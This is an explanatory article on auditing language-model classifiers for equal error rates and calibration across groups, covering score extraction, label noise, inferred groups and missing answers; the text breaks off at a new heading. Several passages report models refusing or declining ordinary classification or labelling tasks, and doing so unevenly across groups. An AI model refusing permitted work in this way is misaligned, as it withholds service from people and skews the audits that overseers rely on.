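# Auditing language model classifiers for equal error rates and calibration across groups

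## Confusion matrices and language models used as classifiers

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as toxic or acceptable, hire or reject, and high risk or low risk. Auditors test its fairness by checking whether its mistakes fall evenly on different groups of people. They run the classifier on cases whose correct answers they already know, count each kind of mistake separately for each group, and compare the rates. Many classifiers also produce a score, such as a 70% chance that a comment is toxic. Auditors then also check whether comments with the same score are toxic equally often in every group.

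Building a classifier used to mean training it on labelled examples of the task. A large language model doesn't need that step. Someone writes a question, pastes in a comment or a CV, and gets a category back. A prompted classifier can be running within minutes, and whoever set it up may never have looked at a labelled example, so they may not know how often it is wrong or about whom. The methods for auditing classifiers are older than language models and apply to them almost unchanged. Getting a score from a system that produces text is a newer problem, and the choice of method can change what an audit finds.

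### The four counts and their rates

A confusion matrix is a table that counts a classifier's true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The audit needs one for each group. For example, a toxicity filter might classify 1,000 comments about group A and 1,000 about group B. Human raters have already labelled every comment, and the audit uses their labels as the true labels. They found 100 toxic comments about A and 300 about B. If "positive" means toxic, a true positive is a toxic comment that the filter marked toxic, and a false positive is a harmless comment that it marked toxic. False negatives are toxic comments that the filter let through, and true negatives are harmless comments that it let through.

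| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 240 |
| False negatives | 20 | 60 |
| False positives | 45 | 105 |
| True negatives | 855 | 595 |
| Base rate | 10% | 30% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 5% | 15% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 64% | 70% |

The rates differ mainly in what they divide by. The base rate is the share of a group's comments that are truly toxic. The FNR divides the misses by all the truly toxic comments, 20 out of 100 for comments about A and 60 out of 300 for comments about B. The FPR divides the false alarms by all the harmless comments, 45 out of 900 for A and 105 out of 700 for B. The PPV divides the truly toxic comments that the filter caught by all the comments it marked toxic, 80 out of 125 for A and 240 out of 345 for B.

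The filter catches toxic comments equally well in both groups, but a harmless comment about B is three times as likely to be removed as a harmless comment about A. The raw false alarms, 105 for B and 45 for A, understate this gap because there are fewer harmless comments about B. Pooling the groups hides the gap by giving a single FPR of about 9%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5% for A and 83.5% for B, but some of that difference is not due to unequal treatment. If the filter had the same 5% FPR in both groups, accuracy for B would still be only 90.5%, because the filter makes mistakes more often on toxic comments and B has more of them.

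The PPV, by contrast, is slightly higher for B, meaning that a larger share of the marked comments were marked correctly. Both measures come from the same table. The false positive rate is the relevant one if the concern is people whose harmless comments are removed, while the PPV shows how far a moderator can trust a mark.

Most verdicts are based on a score. The filter gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 and marks it toxic if the score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the filter marks fewer comments, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. The rates in the table are for one threshold only.

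### Where comparison by group comes from

The current practice of comparing error rates by group dates to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score from Northpointe that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and ProPublica treated anything higher as a positive.

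The confusion matrices cover 7,214 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Under a stricter threshold that counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive, the ratio of Black to white defendants' false positive rates grew from about two to about three.

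*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a published rejoinder, argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS. Part of the disagreement is visible in the counts. The PPV was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, and on that measure the score does not look harsher on Black defendants. The base rates also differed: 51% of the Black defendants in the tables reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

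In October of the same year Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the comparison its standard definitions. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the verdict and G for the group. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 0, this means that the FPRs are equal, and with y = 1, that the true positive rates (one minus the FNR) are equal. Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only the second. They had in mind positives that people want, such as a loan for someone who would repay it. In moderation, a positive is a penalty, so some later work, including Atwood and colleagues' *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), uses "equal opportunity" to mean equal FPRs. The toxicity filter above passes the original test and fails the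 later one, so a claim of "equal opportunity" is close to useless unless it specifies the rate.

These definitions use only the verdict, true label and group for each case. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious because they ignore how the classifier works inside. Auditors can therefore apply them to a commercial product whose internals are hidden, or to a language model that nobody fully understands. But Hardt and colleagues also proved that two situations with different causes, and perhaps different claims to being fair, can produce identical statistics, so no test of this type can distinguish them.

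Both the reporters and the computer scientists had predecessors. ProPublica credits its method to a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, which found that another risk score had wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans in a work-release programme as high risk, against 27.7% of Caucasians. The definitions are older still, and Hutchinson and Mitchell recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) that researchers in educational testing had worked through much of this by the 1970s. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Peterson and Novick considered the equivalent of equalized odds in 1976, though they did not recommend it. Work on quantitative definitions then mostly stopped, partly because of a growing sense that each criterion reflected its own values and that statistics could not determine which to use.

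### From a prompt to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In ordinary chat, a chatbot writes its reply by drawing tokens from those probabilities one after another. A prompted classifier needs only the probabilities for the first token of its answer.

The first step is to put the case in a prompt with a question about it. Atwood and colleagues follow each comment with an instruction to categorise it for toxicity, a short list of what counts as toxic (threats, insults, attacks on identity and so on), and an instruction to output Yes if it is toxic and No otherwise. The prompt can also list the options by letter and ask for the letter, whether there are two categories or more. *System1-Arena* (2026), a comparison of models on quick decisions, adds a system message telling the model to reply with the label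 only, and ends the prompt exactly where the model's reply would start.

The next step is to read the log probabilities of the label tokens at that position. Because "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) recommends adding up the probabilities of every spelling of the same answer.

Suppose the log probability is −0.5 for "Yes" and −1.2 for "No". Those are probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.30, and the remaining 0.09 belongs to all the other tokens the model might have produced. Dropping the remainder and rescaling gives the score:

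score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.61 / 0.91 ≈ 0.67.

The score depends only on the difference between the two log probabilities. That difference is 0.7 here, so the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)), or about 0.67. The classifier then compares the score with a threshold, and it labels this comment toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The usual default is 0.5, which amounts to picking the more probable label.

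The rescaling can hide how unlikely the model was to give either label. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.02 and "No" of 0.01, the score would be the same 0.67, although the model was almost certain to output something else, possibly a refusal. The labels' combined probability before rescaling is easy to record, and an audit probably should include it.

Language models also tend to favour an option for its position in the list, so *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) puts each question with the options in every order and averages the results. The accompanying software turns rows of US census data into short descriptions of people, asks a model, for example, whether the person earned more than $50,000, and computes the score from the letters A and B as above. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) advises against using raw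 scores where labelled examples exist, because they shift with the phrasing of the prompt and may not suit the population at hand. It first refits the log probabilities with a small logistic regression.

Scores can also crowd near 1. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that 65% to 94% of the scores based on token probabilities from Llama-70B and GPT-4o mini were above 0.99. Scores like 0.9991 and 0.9999 still rank the cases, but a system that stores two decimals records both as 1.00, so no threshold can separate them. A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds (the difference between the two log probabilities) by a constant. Log-odds of 7 and 9 both round to a score of 1.00, but dividing the log-odds by 3.5 gives scores of 0.88 and 0.93. Scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so with exact thresholds it doesn't change which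 cases can be told apart. With rounded scores, it raised the share of cases that GPT-4o mini could decide within a 5% error limit from at most 5% to between 63% and 75%.

Label probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. For GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model, *System1-Arena* takes the label probabilities after the reasoning has finished. Each probability is therefore conditional on one particular chain of reasoning, and a second run could produce different reasoning and a different probability for the same comment.

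### Other ways to get a score

The simplest alternative is to ask for a number. Cruz and colleagues also tried this on the census task, with a question about the probability that the person's income is above $50,000 and a request for an answer between 0 and 1. They started the answer with "0." so that digits would follow. The numbers mostly ranked people a little less well than the letter probabilities did. For GPT-4o mini the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, went from 0.85 to 0.83. The small instruction-tuned Gemma 2B dropped from 0.73 to 0.50, which is guessing. (Calibration is a different matter, and there the spoken numbers often did better.)

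Asking the model to state a probability is now the normal fallback for reasoning models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses rescaled Yes and No probabilities for non-reasoning models and stated probabilities for reasoning models. When a reply does not fit the format, it records 0.5 for each answer, which happened less than once in a thousand times. This rule would be a poor one if unusable replies were common, because it assigns a middling score to cases the model never scored.

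An auditor can also estimate the score by asking the model the same question many times and taking the share of Yes answers. If the model replies with the label straight away and the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its choices are) is 1, this share estimates the same probability that the log probabilities give directly. However, a precise estimate requires many samples. With a true score of 0.5, ten samples leave a standard error of 0.16, and reducing it to 0.05 requires a hundred samples, or 200,000 calls for a test set of 2,000 comments. Sampling has an advantage with reasoning models, because each sample includes a fresh chain of reasoning and the share of Yes answers averages over them.

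The last method uses the model's internal activations. Atwood and colleagues ran the wrapped comments through the model, extracted the activations of its last layer (the internal numbers from which it computes its output), and trained a logistic regression to predict the true label from them. Strictly, this is no longer a prompted classifier, since it learns from labelled examples, and it requires access that most commercial providers do not give. With Google's PaLM 2 S, a model now several generations old, the regression separated toxic from harmless comments better than the Yes and No probabilities did, but its error rates were less even across groups. The prompted version's FPR for comments in the Muslim group was 1.89 times its FPR for the Christian group, and the regression's was 2.24 times, so the audit result changed with the method of reading the answer even though the model and comments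 were the same.

### When the provider withholds the probabilities

Reading log probabilities used to be the standard approach for commercial models too, but it no longer works for the strongest ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for log probabilities whenever the model reasons, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents how to call Claude through OpenAI's software library, says that the request is ignored and the response field is always empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash had. The reply was that this is intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still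 read all of its log probabilities.

An auditor who has only verdicts cannot vary the threshold. With scores for the running example, the auditor could try every threshold, plot how FPR and FNR trade off in each group, and find out whether another threshold would lower the 15% without letting through too many toxic comments. Verdicts alone give one pair of rates per group, so the auditor cannot tell whether the filter ranks comments about B badly or ranks them well but has its threshold in the wrong place, and these faults need different fixes. Without scores, the auditor also cannot check whether scores mean the same thing in each group.

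Some interfaces instead return only the most probable tokens. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o showed only the top 20, so researchers had to choose a value for any label outside them. Xian and colleagues entered a log probability of −50, in effect zero. *MoVa* (2025), on classifying moral values in text, gives the chosen label a score of 1.0 when its opposite is missing from the top 20. With two labels, truncation has a limited effect. A token outside the top 20 cannot have a probability above 1/21, or just under 5%, so when the model nearly always answers with one of the labels, only scores near 0 or 1 are affected. But those cases all end up tied, which is a problem if the sensible threshold is at 0.01. The problem is worse with many categories, as in Xian and colleagues' dataset of biographies with 28 occupations, where several labels could easily be missing at once.

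*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a partial way around a hidden score. A model asked for Yes or No compares the hidden logits of the two tokens and answers with the larger. Some interfaces let the user add a constant to a chosen token's logit. To test whether the hidden score is at least t, the user adds log((1 − t)/t) to the logit of "Yes". For t = 0.9 this constant is −2.2, so the model answers "Yes" only if its original score was at least 0.9. Each call reveals one bit, which is whether the score reaches the threshold. An auditor could run the same comments at several thresholds and recover the trade-off between errors without seeing any scores. This requires an interface that supports the setting, and Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores it.

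### The threshold inside the prompt

Most people who use a language model as a classifier ask for a label and never see a score or choose a threshold. The wording of the prompt sets the threshold implicitly. For example, "Answer Yes if the comment is toxic" and "answer Yes if the comment could upset anyone" set different thresholds for the same comments. Rewording the prompt can also change how the model ranks the comments, so it is a less precise way to adjust the threshold than changing a number. An audit that changes the prompt is therefore effectively testing a different classifier, even if the model is the same.

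The sampling temperature also affects the confusion matrix. At temperature 0 the model gives the more probable label, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. At temperature 1 it samples the label according to its probability. If 100 harmless comments each have a toxicity score of 0.3, the filter marks none of them toxic at temperature 0 and about 30 at temperature 1, with a different 30 on each run. Auditors can no longer always choose the temperature. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any value below 1, according to Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-6 guide drops the setting for any model that reasons. A confusion matrix from one run of such a model is one of many possible matrices, and auditors need repeated runs to see how much they vary.

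The default threshold of 0.5 can also be badly wrong for the task. In Cruz and colleagues' census test, the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B had an AUC of 0.84, better than the 0.79 of a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million people. But its accuracy at the default threshold was 37%, half that of the regression. The model ranked people by income quite well but classified nearly all of them as earning more than $50,000. A user who saw only these classifications would have concluded that the model couldn't distinguish people by income, when a higher threshold would have corrected most of the problem.

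A classifier that marks everyone positive has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues noted. An audit therefore has to report the error rates themselves as well as the gap between groups.

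## The labels an audit depends on, and missing answers

An auditor must know a case's group, the right answer, and the classifier's answer before entering the case in a confusion matrix. The toxicity filter example assumed all three were known. In a real audit, "group" can mean several things, the labels treated as correct contain mistakes, and some replies contain no verdict. Any of these problems can create a false gap between groups or hide a real one.

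### Whose group it is

The toxicity results in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* come from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. A comment belongs to the Muslim group if it mentions Muslims, so a higher FPR for that group means that the filter more often removes harmless comments about Muslims, whoever wrote them. The instructions that Atwood and colleagues tested likewise refer to comments that mention Judaism or Jewish people, although their stated aim of treating "content from all demographics" equally sounds like it concerns who wrote the comments. People often write about their own communities, so comments about a group and comments by its members overlap, but the dataset can't show by how much.

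A gap between groups of authors would mean that the filter removes harmless comments by members of one group more often, whatever they write about. Measuring it requires knowing each author's group, which public datasets rarely record. Some auditors use dialect as a stand-in, or add a profile that states the user's identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) treats these as separate signals and compares how models respond to each.

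In other datasets, the group label applies to the person the text or record describes. Xian and colleagues used BiasBios, a set of biographies covering 28 occupations, where the gender labels come from the pronouns in each biography. ACSIncome contains US census survey records, and COMPAS contains defendants' records.

| Dataset | Whose group | True label | A false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | People the comment mentions | Raters' judgement of toxicity | A harmless comment marked toxic |
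| BiasBios | Subject of the biography | Subject's occupation | A person assigned an occupation they don't have |
| ACSIncome | Person in the survey record | Income above $50,000 | A lower earner classed as a higher earner |
| COMPAS | Defendant | New arrest within two years | A defendant with no new arrest rated higher risk |

An FPR gap is easiest to interpret for COMPAS, where a false positive can lead to someone being jailed. For BiasBios, the auditor has to treat each occupation in turn as the positive class. A gap for "nurse" might mean that the classifier mislabels women in other jobs as nurses more often than it does men in other jobs. For ACSIncome, the harm depends on the use. A lender that overestimates someone's income may approve a loan, while a welfare office that does so may refuse support.

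Often nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to, so the auditor uses a tool to infer it from a name, an address or a way of writing. The audit then measures the gap between inferred groups, and the tool puts some people in the wrong one.

### When the true labels are wrong

Suppose raters check the labels more carefully and find that 35 of the filter's 105 false positives about group B were toxic after all. Those 35 leave both the numerator and the denominator of the FPR, which falls from 105/700, or 15%, to 70/665, or 10.5%. The gap with group A falls from 10 points to 5.5, although the filter has not changed. Group B's FNR also falls, from 20% to 60/335, or 18%, so the two groups' FNRs are no longer equal.

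The effect depends on which comments the raters mislabeled. If they had overlooked 35 toxic comments that the filter let through, B's FPR would rise slightly, to 15.8% (105/665), and its FNR would jump to 28% (95/335).

Labels can also hide a gap, most easily when the raters and the filter make the same mistakes. If 40 of the 240 true positives about B were really harmless jokes that both had misclassified, the correct FPR would be 145/740, or nearly 20%. Testing against the original labels would not reveal this, because the 40 errors would count as correct.

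Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how far such mistakes can move each rate. Let α be the share of a group's cases that are truly positive but carry a negative label. Let p₀₁ be the share that the recorded labels count as false positives, and p₀₀ the share they count as true negatives. The true FPR then satisfies

(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α).

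For group B with α = 0.035, the bounds are the 10.5% and 15.8% above. An auditor who can guess how many labels are wrong, but not which ones, can at least report this range.

Fogliato and colleagues applied the bounds to COMPAS, where the label records new arrests but the court wants to predict new offences. People who reoffend without being caught are labelled as not reoffending, and police do not catch everyone equally. They cite survey evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing matters much less.

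A common defence of COMPAS attributes its unequal error rates to unequal base rates. Fogliato and colleagues therefore considered a case in which white defendants actually reoffended at the recorded rate for Black defendants, but some white reoffenders were never arrested (α = 0.12). For simplicity, they assumed that the labels for Black defendants were correct and that there were no false arrests. With ProPublica's counts, both error-rate gaps would remain despite equal offending. The white FPR would be between about 5% and 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants, and the white FNR would be between about 37% and 60%, compared with 28% for Black defendants.

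Counting uncaught white reoffenders as reoffenders would probably have widened at least one of the gaps between white and Black error rates. The two gaps couldn't both have narrowed. The white false positive rate would rise towards the Black rate only if COMPAS had rated fewer than 23% of these people as higher risk, and the white false negative rate would fall towards the Black rate only if it had rated more than 52% of them as higher risk.

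### When there is no agreed answer

A post may have no correct label if it contains a reclaimed slur, a word of abuse that members of the targeted group use among themselves. In the earlier cases a correct label existed, even if the raters missed it. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. They recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, who each labelled posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed.

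The annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, once assuming that its author belonged to the group and once assuming that the author did not. Agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged across slurs from 0.17 to 0.20 for in-group authors and from −0.06 to 0.25 for out-group authors. Even on whether the slur was derogatory, alpha never exceeded 0.33, while researchers usually consider 0.80 high. One post used the b-word for women and said that they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator read it as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense, and they gave it opposite labels.

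Chance and colleagues then compared the share of annotators who would report each post with the score from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective's scores roughly matched the annotators' judgments of the posts when they assumed an outsider had written them. The same classification of the same text can therefore be right or wrong depending on the author, and a filter given only the text cannot distinguish these cases. An FPR for such posts means little unless the auditor states whose authorship the true labels are based on.

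The panel was small, and its members came through networks for AI researchers such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so the study doesn't show how common each view is. But it does undermine the usual remedy for doubtful labels, which is to ask members of the affected group and take the majority answer.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) still needed one answer per post to test moderation systems, so they used the majority vote on whether the slur was reclaimed. They tested Perspective API and eight older models, four general-purpose and four built for moderation. Agreement between the systems' answers and the majority vote, measured by Cohen's κ (where 0 is chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs and was almost always negative for the n-word. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's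 Omni-Moderation beat that, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard marked every reclaimed post as harmful, but through a check designed for requests to a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of how it judges posts.

These scores are hard to interpret. The majority votes were on the type of reclamation, and the annotators' alpha on that question was between 0.05 and 0.18. Another panel of the same size could easily have produced different majorities. A κ near zero might mean that a classifier misreads reclaimed language, or that the majority label is itself close to random. It would be more informative to calculate the error rates under each assumption about the author, and to report them separately for posts on which the annotators mostly agreed.

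### Test data the model has already seen

Even with good labels, a public dataset can give a misleading audit because the model may have been trained on it. If the model has memorized the answers, both error rates fall in every group and the gap between groups shrinks, but these improvements would not carry over to new cases.

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested for memorisation by giving models the opening rows of a data file and asking them to continue it word for word. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 405B could all do so for Adult, an older census income dataset popular in fairness research, but none showed signs of having memorised rows from the middle of the file. Bordt and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 2022 survey records from ACSIncome, a dataset designed to be similar to Adult, and found no sign of memorisation.

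They also measured how much memorisation raised accuracy. Slightly altering the numbers and reformatting the data lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorised datasets and made no difference on the new ones.

A positive result in these tests is close to proof that a model memorised the data, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it did not, because the prompt may fail to draw out text the model has memorised. The tests found no sign that models had memorised ACSIncome, but those models are now several generations old, and the 2022 records have since been public for years. Bordt and colleagues did not test Civil Comments, BiasBios or COMPAS, all of which have been public for longer.

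*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that models might reproduce memorised "safe" answers to bias benchmarks and so appear fairer than they are. The paper tested models on BBQ, a public set of questions about stereotypes, and they still gave measurably biased answers when the option of a neutral answer was missing. The paper takes this as strong evidence of genuine behaviour, but memorised answers could still have reduced the measured bias. Testing on fresh cases, collected after the model's training data ends, is a better safeguard.

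### Groups inferred from names

US law generally bars lenders from recording an applicant's race, except for mortgages, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For race r, surname s and place of residence g, it calculates

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r),

where the first factor comes from census tables of surnames and the second is the share of all people of race r who live in that place. The formula assumes that, within a race, surname and residence are unrelated.

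Errors in inferring authors' groups mix the true groups together, which can make the measured gap between them too small. Suppose an audit of the toxicity filter infers whether each comment's author belongs to group A or B, and the true FPRs are 5% for A and 15% for B. Among harmless comments, 90% of those assigned to A are by members of A, and 80% of those assigned to B are by members of B. If the assignment errors are unrelated to the filter's verdicts, the measured FPR is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6% for A and 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13% for B, so the measured gap is 7 percentage points instead of 10.

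Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derived the same mixing for regressions that use inferred race. But in their data on North Carolina car insurance, the errors in inferred race varied with a neighbourhood's racial make-up and wealth and were correlated with prices. In such cases, inferred race can either shrink or exaggerate a gap. Inferred groups alone generally cannot determine the size of a gap in true positive or true negative rates, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds for FPR gaps, under certain conditions on how the verdicts, the true groups and the inferred probabilities are related.

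Language models are an obvious candidate for better inference, since their training text includes names from around the world. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) compared three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B) with seven traditional tools. They used 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and 300 authors cited in political science journals. The prompt asked for a category and allowed "Unknown". The table shows some of the results for the 17,998 voters in the four main racial categories. Coverage is the share of voters to whom a tool gave a usable label.

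| Tool | Coverage | Correct, of those labelled | Correct, of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyethnicity (neural network trained on voter files) | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| BISG with census tract | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |

Haiku looks like the best tool in one column and the worst in the next because it mostly labelled the easy names. On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%. When Pipal and colleagues also let pyethnicity skip the less certain half of its predictions, it was right 94.1% of the time. Haiku labelled only a quarter of Black voters, so it correctly identified only 17% of all Black voters.

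Results for the Chinese names were similar. Haiku assigned a gender to 8% of them and matched the name's majority gender for 85% of those. Genderize.io, a commercial tool, labelled 79% and matched 70% of those. The two were equally accurate on the names that both labelled, but Gemini was still about 7 points more accurate than Genderize.io on the names they shared. The language models also did better than pyethnicity on the cited authors, an international group for whom pyethnicity's American training data was probably less useful. Pyethnicity's accuracy was 71% and Haiku's was 89.5%, though Haiku again left about a third of the authors unlabelled.

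Coverage also depended heavily on the prompt. In a trial with 200 voters, telling Haiku that the labels were for aggregate research raised its coverage from 50% to 82% but cut its accuracy on labelled names from 80% to 61%. Asking for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race reduced coverage to 1%.

Pipal and colleagues then measured how well the labels reproduced known differences between groups. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 53 points. Treating each tool's labels as true understated the gap by 36% to 65%, because every inferred group included people from other groups. Haiku came closest, with a gap of about 34 points. Weighting each voter by the tool's probabilities understated the gap even more, by 58% to 81%.

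One method, BIRDiE, produced main estimates within 3 points of the true gap. It is a statistical model that estimates race and the outcome together, starting from BISG probabilities and using the outcome as evidence about each person's race. It requires probabilities rather than bare labels, and it assumes that the outcome is unrelated to a person's name once race and place are known. With less informative probabilities, its estimates were off by up to 12 points when the researchers let the party shares vary by county.

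Missing labels caused a different kind of error. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but with Haiku's labels the difference appeared to be about 10 years. Pipal and colleagues recalculated the gap using the voters' true race, but only for the voters Haiku had labelled. Leaving out the unlabelled voters accounted for 4.4 of the roughly 6 extra years. Haiku had answered "Unknown" mostly for older Black voters, whose average age was 55, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young. Reweighting by race can't correct this, because the selection happens within each race. Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's nearly eliminated the error in the age gap, but made the error in the party gap larger than with Haiku alone.

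Combining the language models' answers with BISG raised the accuracy of individual labels from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, but did not demonstrably improve BIRDiE's estimates. The models may have seen the public voter file in training, but Haiku was only 1.1 points less accurate on 675 people who registered after its training data ended (95% interval from 5.0 points less to 2.7 points more).

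An audit with inferred groups is subject to the same mixing and selection, because an FPR is also an average within a group, the share of the group's harmless comments that the filter marks. These results concern party and age rather than error rates, and they come from one state, so the distortions could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

The classifier under audit may also fail to give an answer. Suppose the filter refuses to judge 140 of the 700 harmless comments about B, and marks 70 of the remaining 560 as toxic. If the auditor drops the refusals, B's FPR is 70/560, or 12.5%. Counting them as unmarked gives 70/700, or 10%, and counting them as marked gives 210/700, or 30%. If A has an FPR of 5% and no refusals, B's FPR is between two and six times A's, depending on how the auditor counts refusals, which many audits don't report.

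The right choice depends on what the platform does with a comment that the filter refuses to judge. If it publishes the comment, the refusal has the effect of a negative verdict, and 10% is correct. If it holds the comment back, the effect on the author is the same as if the filter had marked it toxic, and 30% is correct. If it sends the comment to a moderator, the refusal is a separate outcome that delays the comment. Dropping refusals is correct only if the filter would have marked the refused comments toxic at the same rate as the others, which seems unlikely when it refuses the comments it classes as sensitive.

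Counting refusals as unmarked gives the lowest possible FPR but the highest possible FNR, so an auditor who uses a different rule for each rate can make a filter look better than it could be in use.

Refusal rates differ across groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher refusal rates for transgender men and women than for men in general, and lower rates for Americans than for Mexicans. In *VISTA* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about pictures of people, Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people. Four of the six models tested refused at most 2.2% of the time, so the problem can be negligible for some models.

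*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows how an audit can miss such a difference. Three small models answered questions about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, and only Llama 3.1 8B refused any. On one set of questions it refused 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 for Americans. On another, the counts were 58 and 33. Dropping the refusals removed this difference from the results. Including them was no better, because a polite refusal contains no offensive words. Scored with a word list for biased language, the answers about North Koreans were 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans when refusals were dropped, and 1.95 times as biased when they were included. Counting the refusals therefore made the model appear to treat North Koreans better, even though it refused more often for them. This experiment scored generated text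 rather than classifications, but a toxicity audit that counts refusals as unmarked comments makes the same mistake if the platform blocks those comments.

Searching for standard phrases can miss refusals. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", and at first missed 20 refusals on the second set because the model used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 concerned North Koreans. Without the correction, the ratio of refusal rates would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. Other refusals contain no standard phrase. *VISTA* also counts blank replies and general statements about not judging by appearance as refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* counts requests for clarification, on the grounds that the underlying task is the same in every condition, so a real need for more information would not arise more often in one than in another. Two people checked a sample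 of its automatic refusal labels and found no false alarms and very few misses.

A reply can also be unreadable without being a refusal, such as when a reasoning model runs out of space before it reaches a label. Automatic rules for such replies may decide how they are classified without anyone noticing. *From Prompts to Posteriors* gives them a score of 0.5, so a filter that marks only scores above 0.5 would treat them all as harmless.

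The sample reporting template in *Position* (2026) keeps refusals in all the other measures and also gives the refusal rate for each group. An auditor of a toxicity filter could also divide the comments about each group into toxic and harmless, and publish how many of each the filter marked as toxic, left unmarked, refused to classify or gave an unreadable answer to. Readers could then calculate the error rates using whichever rule for counting missing answers fits their own platform.

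## Comparing false positive and false negative rates

After dealing with missing answers, an auditor computes a confusion matrix for each group and compares the false positive rates (FPR) and false negative rates (FNR). Equalized odds requires both FPR(A) = FPR(B) and FNR(A) = FNR(B), while equal opportunity requires only one of these equalities.

### One name for two rates

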